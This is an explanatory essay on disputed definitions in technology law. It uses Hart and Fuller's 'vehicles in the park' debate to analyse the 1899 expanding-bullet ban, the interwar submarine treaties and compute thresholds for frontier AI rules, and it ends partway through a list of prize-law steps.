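# Disputed definitions in technology rules: expanding bullets, submarines, autonomous weapons and frontier AI thresholds

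## What a definition does in a rule on technology

Rules on technology include treaties among states, statutes, and the regulations that agencies write under those statutes. A rule's definitions determine which objects or acts it covers, which lawyers call its scope. Governments and companies that agree about the danger of a technology may still disagree about scope, since it determines which of their own weapons, ships or computer programs they must give up or change. States argued over the definitions of "expanding" bullets in 1899 and of "merchant vessel" and "submarine" at the naval conferences of 1921 to 1936, and they have argued over "autonomous" weapons since 2013. The newest disputes are over what counts as a "frontier model", a label for the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, and what counts as a "dangerous capability".

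### The parts of a rule

Suppose a town council bans vehicles from a park to prevent some harm, perhaps noise or injuries to pedestrians. The rule's scope criterion, the feature that decides what it covers, is being a vehicle. The duty it imposes is to stay out. The park keeper decides doubtful cases at the gate, and a court decides them if a driver contests the fine. The council also needs a procedure for changing the wording if it works badly. An argument that seems to be about the word "vehicle" may concern any of these parts. For example, a cyclist may object to the ban itself, while a delivery firm may accept the ban but distrust the keeper.

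The keeper at the gate cannot tell which car will hit a child, and so cannot apply a rule against the harm directly. Drafters therefore use a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for the harm. "Vehicle" is a proxy for noise and danger. Many proxies are numbers, and a threshold is a number on a scale above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives examples from US law, which puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under stricter supervision and limits lead in the accessible parts of young children's products to 100 parts per million. Most risks vary continuously, as the report notes, but a threshold cuts at one point, so a bank with $249 billion in assets falls below the line even though it is hardly safer than one with $250 billion.

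Any proxy errs in two directions. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases it should cover. The park ban keeps out a child's pedal car, which harms nobody, and lets in a galloping horse. In Schuett's examples, a rule that defines AI as a machine that achieves goals covers a program that plays games but omits a driverless car so bad at its job that it fails to recognise pedestrians.

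Schuett also wants a legal definition to be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information usually available, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Precision and flexibility are hard to combine, because wording that settles every case today may fit later technology badly.

### Hart, Fuller and open texture

The park ban is an example from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. A car is in the core, while bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are in the penumbra. These are borderline cases, meaning objects or acts on which informed readers of the same definition disagree. Deduction cannot settle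 them, because objects do not come already classified for legal purposes. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding, and in doing so has to consider what the law ought to be. Hart expected such cases to keep appearing: "Human invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar."

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that words alone do not settle even the core cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but nobody can tell whether the ban ought to cover it without knowing what the ban is for. Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station five dollars. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, and a man who has settled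 down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger has broken the law as worded, but a judge who reads it by its purpose would let the passenger go and fine the other man.

Fifty years later, Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, assessed what this exchange had established. The truck is a weak example because it may have stopped being a vehicle once it could not move from its pedestal. The sleeping passenger is a better example because he was asleep, so the rule's words clearly cover him, yet the result is bad. But Fuller's examples work only because words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose. Had the patriots proposed a bed of poppies instead of a truck, nobody would have thought of the vehicle ban. Hart later conceded that a legal system may use purpose to determine the core of a rule. On Schauer's reading, the two men still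 disagreed about whether every legal system must do so.

Schauer also draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann to distinguish vagueness that drafters can foresee from open texture, a distinction that matters a good deal for technology. A drafter who requires headlights after dark knows that dusk will cause trouble and can add a time of day to the definition. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise term becomes vague when something unforeseen turns up, and a longer definition cannot remove it. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, so that we would not know what to call it.

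When the clear words of a rule lead to a bad result, Fuller holds that whoever decides the case should follow the rule's purpose. Schauer replies that a legal system may sensibly accept some bad results to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from modifying rules according to their own idea of the best outcome. Which approach is better depends largely on who will be deciding and whether the people who must obey trust them. Schauer's argument is stronger between states than inside one, because rival navies have no judge they all trust.

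### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal writers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a "standard". A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, which Montana once imposed, is a standard. Schauer groups Montana's wording with language so vague that it may have no clear core. A Montana court struck down the standard in 1998.

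Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to decide their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court will later call prudent, and the court has to decide after the event. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow separates the question of when the law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Lawmakers can write a simple or a detailed rule in advance, so making a rule precise early does not guarantee that it closely fits the harm.

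When a technology is new, lawmakers have little evidence for any number they write into law, but a company needs to know whether the law will cover an expensive project before starting it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, favours requirements that state principles, together with a regulator free to adapt the rules as the technology changes. Schuett is warier of loose terms, arguing that they only leave the courts to write the definition, with the same difficulties. Both positions assume that a regulator or a court exists.

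### Five kinds of scope criterion

Schuett sorts scope criteria for AI by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. The older weapons rules call for a slightly longer list. Applied to the park, the kinds look like this:

| Kind of criterion | Feature that decides | Park version | Coming example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | How a thing is built | No machine with an engine | "Expanding" bullets |
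| Conduct | What someone does with it | No driving on the paths | Submarine attacks on merchant vessels |
| Purpose | What its makers or users intend it for | Nothing intended for transport | Chemical weapons |
| Measured quantity | A number that someone can read off or calculate | Nothing heavier than 50 kilograms | Computing thresholds for AI models |
| Capability | What it is able to do | Nothing able to outrun a walker | "Dangerous capability" in AI rules |

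"Purpose" has two meanings here. Fuller meant the purpose of the rule, while a purpose-based definition depends on what the object is designed or intended for. If the council bans anything "intended for transport", the memorial truck may stay, without anyone having to ask why the councillors passed the ban.

Drafters can also combine the kinds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use such thresholds in their safety frameworks, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Schuett recommends combinations because a single criterion tends to fit badly. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but they pose very different risks. A second condition excludes harmless cases, but each added condition may also exclude harmful ones.

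AI rules have relied mostly on a measured quantity, the amount of computing behind a model. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used in training, when a developer's computers adjust the numbers inside a model, using large amounts of data, until it performs well. Inference compute is the number used in inference, when the trained model runs on a question or task somebody gives it. Legal thresholds go as high as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

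The appeal of such a number is largely practical. *The California Report* compares possible criteria by how early they can be determined, how hard they are to measure, and whether an outsider can check the result. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas evaluators can establish a model's capabilities only once it exists and its effect on the public only after release. Capabilities are easier for outsiders to check, because a third party can repeat a test of the model but may need to monitor the developer's computers to confirm how much compute went into training it. Outside checks matter because a company that alone decides whether a rule covers it can exempt itself. The report points to an earlier AI policy in New York, where leaving that decision to the regulated companies led to what researchers called "null compliance".

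### Four ways a rule can fail

Some rules fail because the parties never adopt them. Negotiators can spend years on a text that never binds anyone, which is the risk in the talks on autonomous weapons.

Other rules come into force, but people evade them by exploiting the difference between the proxy and the harm. If the council bans anything heavier than 50 kilograms, a manufacturer can sell a fast machine that weighs 49, which complies with the rule but still hurts walkers.

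In abandonment under pressure, by contrast, the parties understand what the rule covers but break it because obeying has become too great a burden, most often in wartime. The submarine rules, discussed below, are an example. Governments may break a rule openly, without disputing what any word means, though they may still offer a reading of the text as an excuse.

A rule can also go out of date even if everybody obeys it, because the technology can change until the rule's fixed criterion no longer picks out the harmful cases. This could happen to a fixed threshold for training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any legal threshold for frontier AI be able to change over time.

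### Treaties, statutes and the veto in the CCW

Statutes and treaties differ most in who decides doubtful cases and in how the wording can change. A legislature can bind a company that opposes the law. A regulator applies the law, and courts settle borderline cases. In the United States, courts can also strike down a statute so vague that people must guess at its meaning. The legislature can amend the statute or authorise the regulator to do so, and *The California Report* urges lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric a threshold uses as well as its value. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Each state interprets the text for itself unless the states have agreed to go before a court, and changing the text requires a new agreement.

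The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, restricts weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It is a framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), which review it at a conference every five years. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each party a veto.

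The procedural texts do not use the word "consensus". As Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute explained in Disarmament Insight (2011), Article 8 of the convention provides only that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they had adopted by consensus. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers back to Article 8. The parties decide by consensus out of habit, and according to a United Nations record of that conference, they had never taken a decision by vote. Caughley thought the ambiguity left room to vote on lesser matters, such as which of two drafts to work from, because the states that opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 had never given up their position.

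In practice, the opposite has happened. In 2021, after objectors blocked an Irish proposal for consultations on incendiary weapons, Ireland complained that states had used consensus to hand "the power of veto to a small number of states", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). States can also block procedural decisions. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the others restricted observers' participation, and the delegates met informally instead, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). A state with a veto can object to a single word rather than reject a treaty outright. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 review conference, Russia refused to accept "negotiate"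 in the mandate for further talks on autonomous weapons, and the other parties settled for "elaborate".

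## "Expanding" bullets: the ban of 1899

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 in the hope of slowing the arms race. No government had a veto, and 22 delegations voted to adopt a ban on expanding bullets. Britain and the United States opposed the ban and did not sign it.

The states that did sign agreed to give up "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", in the translation printed in the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). The declaration gives as examples a bullet with a "hard envelope" that leaves part of the core bare and one whose envelope "is pierced with incisions". The general phrase describes what happens to a bullet when it hits somebody, while the examples describe how it is made, and a bullet can meet one description without the other. The delegates were arguing about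 wounds, which neither description mentions, so even expanding or flattening in the body is a proxy for the wound.

Only two treaties deal specifically with bullets, according to Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces. They are the Hague declaration of 1899 and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, to which the Hague text refers in its opening lines. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908) summarises the earlier declaration. Seventeen powers accepted that the only legitimate object of warfare is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Weapons exceed this object if they needlessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men or make their death inevitable. The powers added a narrow rule to this broad principle by renouncing explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit anyone could check with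 scales. The threshold outlawed exploding rifle bullets but left armies free to fire exploding artillery shells, whose fragments can wound just as badly.

### How a bullet wounds

A bullet of mass *m* travelling at speed *v* has kinetic energy of ½*mv*², but only the energy it transfers to the body causes injury. A bullet that enters at speed *v*₁ and leaves at speed *v*₂ transfers ½*m*(*v*₁² − *v*₂²). For example, a 10-gram bullet has 3,200 joules if it enters at 800 metres a second and 1,800 if it leaves at 600, so it transfers 1,400 joules to the body. If it stopped inside, it would transfer all 3,200.

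How quickly a bullet slows down in tissue depends largely on its frontal area. A bullet that flattens to twice its width has four times the frontal area, so it loses its energy over a shorter path. Fast rifle bullets also push the tissue outward for a few thousandths of a second, opening a cavity much wider than the bullet. Muscle mostly recovers from this stretching, but liver tears and bone shatters.

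For most of the nineteenth century, armies fired large bullets of soft lead, which flattened readily against bone. The rifles of the 1880s and 1890s fired smaller bullets at speeds that smeared soft lead off inside the barrel, so manufacturers enclosed the lead core in a jacket of harder metal, the "envelope" in the Declaration's wording. A fully jacketed bullet keeps its shape. Chas (2026) explains in *Against the laws of humanity* that it travels nose first for some distance before turning side-on, and may leave the body before it has done much damage. The jacket of a soft-point bullet stops short of the nose, leaving bare lead that mushrooms on impact. A hollow-point bullet has a cavity in its nose, and the pressure of tissue entering it forces the nose open.

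Surgeons could tell the wounds of expanding bullets from those of ordinary ones. Cuthbert Wallace, whom Chas quotes, reported from the South African campaign in 1901 that an expanding bullet made an unremarkable entry hole, but that a surgeon who put a finger into it often felt a large, irregular cavity and the ends of a broken bone.

### Britain's objections and Crozier's alternative

A Swiss delegate, Colonel Künzli, raised the subject of expanding bullets, which was not on the Tsar's programme. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands then demanded a formal ban on "dumdum" bullets, named after a British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Britain's Lee-Metford rifle normally fired a fully jacketed bullet, the Mark II. The Dum Dum arsenal made a version with the jacket cut back at the nose, and the Woolwich factory in England later produced hollow-point bullets, the Marks III, IV and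 V. People used the name "dumdum" loosely. The Small Arms Defense Journal applies it to the Mark III, but the British delegate, General Sir John Ardagh, meant only the Indian bullet.

Ardagh argued that the jacketed bullet could not be relied on to stop a charging man. Holls's *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900), an account by a member of the American delegation, prints the speech. Ardagh said that in a small war in India, a man with five bullet holes in him had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. He added that older, wider bullets had stopped people, and nobody had objected to those on humanitarian grounds. The old musket ball was 20 millimetres across, the Martini rifle's bullet 12 and the new Lee-Metford bullet 8. The new bullet therefore had about half the cross-section of the Martini's and a sixth of the musket ball's. Ardagh thought a little expansion only made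 up for the stopping power lost with the smaller calibre.

His evidence from the battle of Omdurman, in Sudan in 1898, was weaker. He said that small British bullets had struck most of the wounded men who escaped, while the larger bullets of the Egyptian army had disabled their targets. This comparison means little unless we know how many men each kind of bullet hit. It also assumes that the British were firing jacketed bullets, but Chas lists Sudan in 1898 among the places where they used expanding ones.

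Ardagh had better grounds for complaining about the experiments of Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen in Germany, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported frightful damage. According to Ardagh, the lead point of the test bullets stuck out beyond the jacket by about the width of the bullet, while the Dum Dum exposed only a small piece of its core. Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian delegate, thought the two bullets similar and added that Britain's use of the Dum Dum in war had shown how cruel its wounds were. The dispute was irrelevant to the proposed ban, because both jackets left part of the core exposed and the wording did not depend on how much.

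Ardagh also wanted an exception for colonial wars. By Hull's account, he told the delegates that a "civilised" soldier who has been hit goes off to an ambulance, but a "savage" keeps advancing and "cuts off your head". Arthur Raffalovich of Russia replied that both enemies were men and deserved the same treatment, and the chairman, Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, said that the meeting made no distinction between enemies. In practice, however, the Declaration does distinguish between them, because it binds the parties only in wars with each other and lapses as soon as a state outside the treaty joins either side. Holls reports that the Dutch delegate van Karnebeek privately told the British on 8 July that the ban would not apply to their colonial wars if the conference attached it to the St Petersburg Declaration. The British still refused. Ardagh said that the army was not altogether satisfied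 with its modified bullets and meant to go on experimenting, and the British feared that a rule about construction would hinder this work.

Captain William Crozier of the United States proposed instead to forbid "bullets which inflict uselessly cruel wounds", and in general any bullet that did more than was necessary to put a man out of action immediately. Crozier gave three reasons, which Hull takes from his report. Armies might one day adopt rifles of still smaller calibre, and a bullet that expanded evenly to the size of an older one might then be the most humane way to make such rifles effective. A ban on expansion alone might also lead designers to make something crueller that did not expand. Finally, the text implicitly condemned a bullet that a civilised army was using, although nobody had presented evidence against it.

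Other delegations objected that this wording was too vague to be effective, vaguer even than the text of 1868. The objection was strong because there was no court to apply Crozier's standard. Any government could have defended its own bullet by claiming that its cruelty served a purpose, whereas an officer who picks up an enemy cartridge can see whether the jacket covers the nose.

The Americans at first expected their government to accept the majority's text, and only Britain opposed it in the early vote of 19 to 1. By the final session the United States had changed sides. Crozier's wording never came to a vote there because the delegations decided, by 17 to 8, to vote on the original text first. They then passed it by 22 to 2, with Portugal abstaining. The United States tried again at the second Hague conference in 1907, but Beernaert ruled that the matter was closed, partly because no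 party had given notice of withdrawing from the Declaration. The Americans objected that they could not withdraw from a declaration they had never signed.

Britain notified its accession on 30 August 1907, a day after Portugal, and accepted the wording it had rejected in 1899. By then it had gone back to fully jacketed rifle bullets. The treaty still did not apply to colonial wars, so Britain gave up little by joining.

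### Humanity, publicity and military interest

In the humanitarian reading of the ban, the delegates acted for the reason they gave, which was to prevent the terrible wounds they had learned of. Chas accepts that the horror was real but argues that military interests mattered as well. She cites historians who describe the Declaration as the product of a media spectacle about British bullets. Few other armies used the bullets in combat, so diplomats who needed a success could easily get one by banning them. The surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch, who appealed to the conference for a ban, thought the bullets perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" and wanted above all to keep them out of European wars. Some historians suspect that Britain talked about colonial wars to hide its wish to use the bullets in Europe too.

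People on the losing side said similar things in 1899. The Spectator reported in June that every delegate outside the "Anglo-Saxon" pair had condemned the British bullet based on misleading experiments. The American editor William Church repeated a claim in *Peace Conference Hypocrites* that the Russian army's latest rifle bullet made worse wounds than the Dum Dum. Both sources were partisan, but a remark by van Karnebeek supports their suspicion. He told the British that Dutch colonial troops were content with fully jacketed bullets, which could reach an enemy behind jungle or a stockade. The Netherlands was therefore asking Britain to give up something its own army did not want.

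The conference's other votes are better evidence. Russia had also proposed that states stop changing the type of musket their armies carried. When delegates asked what counted as a change of type, the Russians supplied numbers, including a minimum weight of 4 kilograms and a limit of 25 shots a minute. Colonel von Schwarzhoff of Germany objected to nearly all of them, and the proposal lost by 14 votes to 4. A Dutch version allowed improvements that left the existing type unchanged. Von Schwarzhoff objected that it did not define these improvements, and it failed on a 10–10 tie. Among the great powers, only Russia voted to ban automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted. Defining a new type of musket was difficult, but governments that rejected both a precise text and a loose one probably did not want the restriction in any wording.

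Self-interest explains why the states could agree on this bullet and on so little else, but not why the wounds had upset so many people, or why armies kept observing the ban long after the quarrel with Britain ended.

### Bullets that fit only part of the definition

Crozier's second warning came true in Britain within about a decade. The Mark VII rifle bullet of 1910 had a complete jacket over its nose, but the front of its core was a light filler such as aluminium, with the lead behind it. Because the weight was at the back, the bullet tended to turn sideways soon after it entered the body. A pointed bullet four times as long as it is wide presents roughly four times its normal frontal area when it travels side-on, about the same as a bullet that has mushroomed to twice its width. The Mark VII could therefore make a very large wound without expanding, and its jacket matched neither example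 in the Declaration.

In September 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II complained to President Woodrow Wilson that the British and French were using dumdum bullets. A surgeon examining a wound from a British Mark VII bullet might well have agreed, although the bullet complied with the wording of the 1899 ban. Both sides made such accusations. *The Kingdom of Serbia*, a report on the conduct of Austro-Hungarian troops in 1914, relied on wounds that army surgeons attributed to dumdums and on fragments of a bullet that was "apparently" of this type.

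Later designs widened the gap. The 5.45-millimetre bullet of the Soviet AK-74 rifle has an air space inside its nose and also turns early. Künzli's 1899 draft might have covered this bullet, since it included bullets whose "empty interior" hinders their direct passage through the body, but the conference preferred the Russian text. Some jacketed bullets break apart once they turn sideways, scattering pieces through the wound. Surgeons who fired rifles into gelatin blocks in the 1980s found that West Germany's version of the standard NATO bullet, which had a thinner jacket, broke up much more readily than the American one. Informed readers disagree about whether a bullet that breaks has "expanded".

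Germany's military manual goes further than the Declaration. *Expanding Bullets*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that the manual lists projectiles that burst or deform in the body, tumble early or cause shock waves that do extensive damage. A handbook edited by the German lawyer Dieter Fleck, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, has the same list and adds shotguns. It bases these additions on the general prohibition of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This makes the wound part of the test again, but it also restores the vagueness that delegates disliked in Crozier's wording.

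Plain lead revolver bullets have no envelope, so neither example applies to them. Soft lead can flatten, but at a revolver's low speed it may keep its shape unless it strikes bone, so it is debatable whether it flattens "easily". In the late 1930s Britain replaced the lead bullet in its .38 service revolver with a jacketed one, partly because officials feared that the lead bullet broke the rule.

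Many American snipers use rifle bullets with a small opening at the tip. The opening is a by-product of closing the jacket at the nose instead of the base, which makes the bullet fly more consistently. In a 1990 legal review, the US Army's lawyers cleared one such bullet for snipers. According to the ICRC, they found that it did not expand or flatten easily and that its accuracy at long range justified the design. In effect, they treated the Declaration's first phrase as the rule and the examples as illustrations. The opposite reading would absurdly ban many ordinary military bullets, which have bare lead at the base and so, strictly speaking, an envelope that does not cover the whole core.

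Police forces use hollow-point bullets, which expand, because they are more likely to stay in the suspect's body and to stop the suspect from shooting back. A pistol bullet is too slow and too short to do much damage by tumbling, so one that keeps its shape makes a narrow hole and may go on to hit a bystander. The Declaration does not prevent police from using expanding bullets because it applies only to war. The ICRC adds that these pistol bullets deposit much less energy than a normal rifle bullet. A soldier may therefore fire a rifle bullet that does more harm than the pistol bullet the Declaration prohibits.

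### Custom, the Rome Statute and the United States

The Declaration at first bound only a limited group of states. The ICRC counts 28 that ratified or joined it in the early twentieth century and six that took over its obligations later. It concludes that the ban now applies in civil wars too and has become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Its evidence comes from military manuals, criminal laws and official statements, many of them from countries that never joined the Declaration. If the ICRC is right, customary law has closed the gap that left colonised peoples unprotected. Most of the military manuals also apply the ban to bullets that expand or flatten easily, without mentioning the jacket.

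The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes the use of expanding bullets in wars between states a war crime. It repeats the wording of 1899, as Coupland and Loye (2003) point out in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*. An amendment of 2010 extended the crime to civil wars. For a conviction, the court's rules also require proof that the accused knew the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect. This is close to the test Crozier proposed, but here it is an additional condition, and there is a court to apply it.

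The United States never joined the Declaration. Several of its military manuals prohibited expanding bullets, and in 1998 it did not dispute that using them should be a crime. But the ICRC also found three Army legal reviews stating that the country would follow the Declaration only so far as it matched the ban on unnecessary suffering. One of them, on a pistol for special forces, allowed expanding ammunition on "a clear showing of military necessity". The ICRC called the American position ambiguous. The position has been clearer since 2015, when the Defense Department's manual on the law of war treated expanding bullets as lawful unless they are designed to cause superfluous injury. The Army has since issued hollow-point ammunition for its new service pistol. Major Joshua Berry, an Army lawyer, had already argued in *Hollow Point Bullets* that it was time to re-examine the Declaration and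 that a distorted history was keeping a useful bullet out of combat.

### Has the ban worked?

Coupland and Loye thought the Declaration could count as effective because they knew of no proven violation in more than a century, despite many accusations.

The finding calls for some caution because such accusations are hard to prove. French doctors had faced this problem in the war of 1870, when newspapers on both sides reported that the enemy was firing the explosive bullets banned two years earlier. *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence* describes how one of them, Thierry, examined a man with more than 15 centimetres of crushed thigh bone and concluded that an ordinary bullet had hit an obstacle and broken up before it struck him. Soft lead could also do similar damage by itself. A wound is therefore poor evidence of the type of bullet that caused it, and no international inspector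 collected cartridges.

Armies also had little reason to cheat. Jacketed bullets penetrate cover better and feed more reliably through automatic weapons, and designers found lawful ways to make them wound severely. Under its own terms, the Declaration ceased to bind the belligerents of the First World War no later than April 1917, when the United States, a non-party, entered. The main armies still did not switch to expanding bullets, which suggests that the norm did have some force of its own.

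The more serious criticism in Coupland and Loye's article is that keeping to the strict wording of the ban does not always achieve the ban's apparent purpose. They drew on a century of research that had explained much better why some bullets make large wounds. The record of compliance does not refute the criticism, because an army can comply perfectly and still inflict wounds as bad as a dumdum's. In the terms used earlier, the construction test is under-inclusive. It may also be over-inclusive, if Ardagh was right that the Indian bullet did less harm than the old Martini's.

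Switzerland tried to fix the rule in the 1990s and again in 2001, with a draft CCW protocol on small-calibre weapons. The draft would have judged a bullet by how much energy it releases per centimetre in the first part of its path through the body, rather than by its construction. This test would have treated tumbling, fragmenting and expanding bullets alike, but it might also have forced armies to replace enormous stocks of ammunition. Several governments, including the United States, replied that the wounds from modern military rifles did not justify a new protocol, and the parties never adopted one.

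## "Merchant vessel" and "submarine": the naval conferences of 1921 to 1936

German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, many of them without warning. Between the wars, the naval powers tried to prevent a repetition. Britain proposed abolishing the submarine as an "offensive" weapon, and the powers negotiated limits on its size and guns and agreed on what it must do before sinking a merchant ship. They disagreed about what made a weapon offensive, how to measure a ship's tonnage and, above all, which ships counted as merchant vessels, but nobody disputed what a submarine was.

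### Was the submarine an offensive weapon?

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have submarines, and Britain wanted the other navies to give up theirs too. It made its main attempt at the Washington conference of 1921–22, where the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met to end a race in building battleships. Lord Lee, who headed the British Admiralty, called the submarine an offensive weapon whose real use was to destroy commerce, which meant "murder and piracy". He offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet, about 80,000 tons, if the others did the same. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, explained the offer to the New Zealand government by noting that an average of no more than nine or ten German submarines near the British coasts had kept at least 3,000 British vessels occupied.

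Albert Sarraut, for France, called the same weapon defensive. France had just accepted a battle fleet one-third the size of Britain's, and Sarraut argued that submarines allowed a country with few battleships to protect its coasts and colonies. If Germany had misused its submarines, he argued, that was a reason to condemn Germany rather than the submarine. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, asked why 175,000 tons of French battleships needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for them. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* recounts that Lee then produced an article in which Castex, a French naval officer, wrote that Germany was right to wage unrestricted submarine warfare and that the submarine could overthrow British naval power. Admiral de Bon of France called the article a "monstrosity" and repudiated it.

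The submarine was both a defensive and an offensive weapon, since the same boat could wait outside its own ports for an invading fleet or cross an ocean to sink grain ships. The label depended on how the submarine was used, and each government had in mind the use it feared or needed. A committee advising the American delegation, whose report appears in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, called the submarine "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers". Abolishing it would therefore have made the strongest surface fleets even stronger. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Between the Wars*, Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence conceded in 1927 that Britain had more to fear from submarines than any other power.

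The United States was willing to accept the abolition of submarines in 1919, opposed it in 1921 and supported it in 1930, although submarines had not become more offensive in the meantime. In a later essay for the Naval Submarine League, Douglas attributes the last change partly to Japan's having replaced Britain as the main threat to the United States.

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in 1932, asked committees of experts to identify, among all weapons, those that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. The naval experts could not agree. The British and Americans wanted to list the submarine but not the battleship, while several states with smaller fleets wanted the reverse. Japan and then Germany withdrew from the conference, which sat for more than two years and ended without a treaty.

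### Limits in tons and inches

A limit on tonnage avoids the question of what a weapon is for, but it still requires a definition of tonnage. At Washington the Americans proposed limits of 90,000 tons of submarines each for themselves and Britain and 54,000 tons for Japan. Lee objected that these limits would let the main navies expand their submarine fleets. Douglas notes that the two delegations were also measuring tonnage differently. The British had counted displacement on the surface, while the Americans had counted displacement under water, which is larger because a submarine dives by flooding its ballast tanks.

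Correcting the mistake did not produce an agreement. The Americans lowered their offer to 60,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. The other three navies would keep their existing tonnage, about 31,000 each for France and Japan and 21,000 for Italy. France insisted on 90,000, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller warships it would need for hunting submarines. The conference ended without any limit on submarines. France and Japan took particular advantage of this during the 1920s, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

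The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits on submarines. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* defines a submarine's "standard displacement" as its displacement on the surface with its crew, engines, weapons, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water. This settled the confusion of 1921. It also meant that the fuel navies with distant colonies needed for long range did not count against their allowance, although range largely determined which shipping a submarine could reach.

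| What the treaty limited | Limit | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement of a submarine | 2,000 tons | All five signed, but France and Italy did not ratify |
| Calibre of its guns | 5.1 inches (130 mm) | The same |
| Larger submarines, as an exception | Three per navy, up to 2,800 tons and 6.1 inches | The same |
| Total submarine tonnage at the end of 1936 | 52,700 tons each | United States, British Commonwealth, Japan |

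France could also count among its three exceptions the *Surcouf*, an already launched submarine of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns. Because the treaty limited total tonnage, each navy had to choose between larger submarines and more of them. It could have 26 of 2,000 tons or 52 of 1,000, and the Americans responded by designing a class of about 1,100 tons.

Numerical limits, like the later compute thresholds for AI models, gave builders a figure to design to. The Washington conference restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the major navies promptly built cruisers of exactly that size. It also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 to escape the definition. The 1930 treaty closed this gap by counting a ship as a carrier "whatever its displacement". It also divided cruisers by whether their guns exceeded 6.1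 inches. Japan had used up its allowance of the more heavily armed kind, so it gave its *Mogami* class guns of exactly 6.1 inches and replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaty expired.

Other governments lied about the size of their ships. The treaty required each party to tell the others the displacement, dimensions and largest gun of a new warship within a month of starting it and again on completion. Japan declared the *Mogami* at 8,500 tons when it was at least 1,000 tons heavier. Italy's *Zara* class was nominally 10,000 tons, but British officials discovered that it exceeded 11,000 when one of the ships needed repairs in dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936. The definition of standard displacement was clear enough to show that both governments had broken it, but no inspector checked the declared figures and the treaty provided no way to weigh a foreign ship.

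A party could also announce an increase in its total if it believed that new construction by an outside power threatened its security, and the other parties bound by the totals could then increase theirs in proportion. The totals lapsed at the end of 1936, by which time Japan had left the treaty system. A second London treaty kept the limits of 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns for each submarine. These limits were a poor proxy for the danger to merchant shipping, because a small submarine can sink a large liner. The type Germany used most in the Atlantic during the next war displaced less than 800 tons on the surface.

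### What a submarine had to do before sinking a merchant ship

The third approach left navies free to build submarines and restricted what they did with them. Under the old law of naval warfare, often called prize law or the cruiser rules, a warship that met a merchant ship had to proceed in stages:

1. It ordered the ship to stop, with a signal or a warning shot, and could use force if the ship refused.
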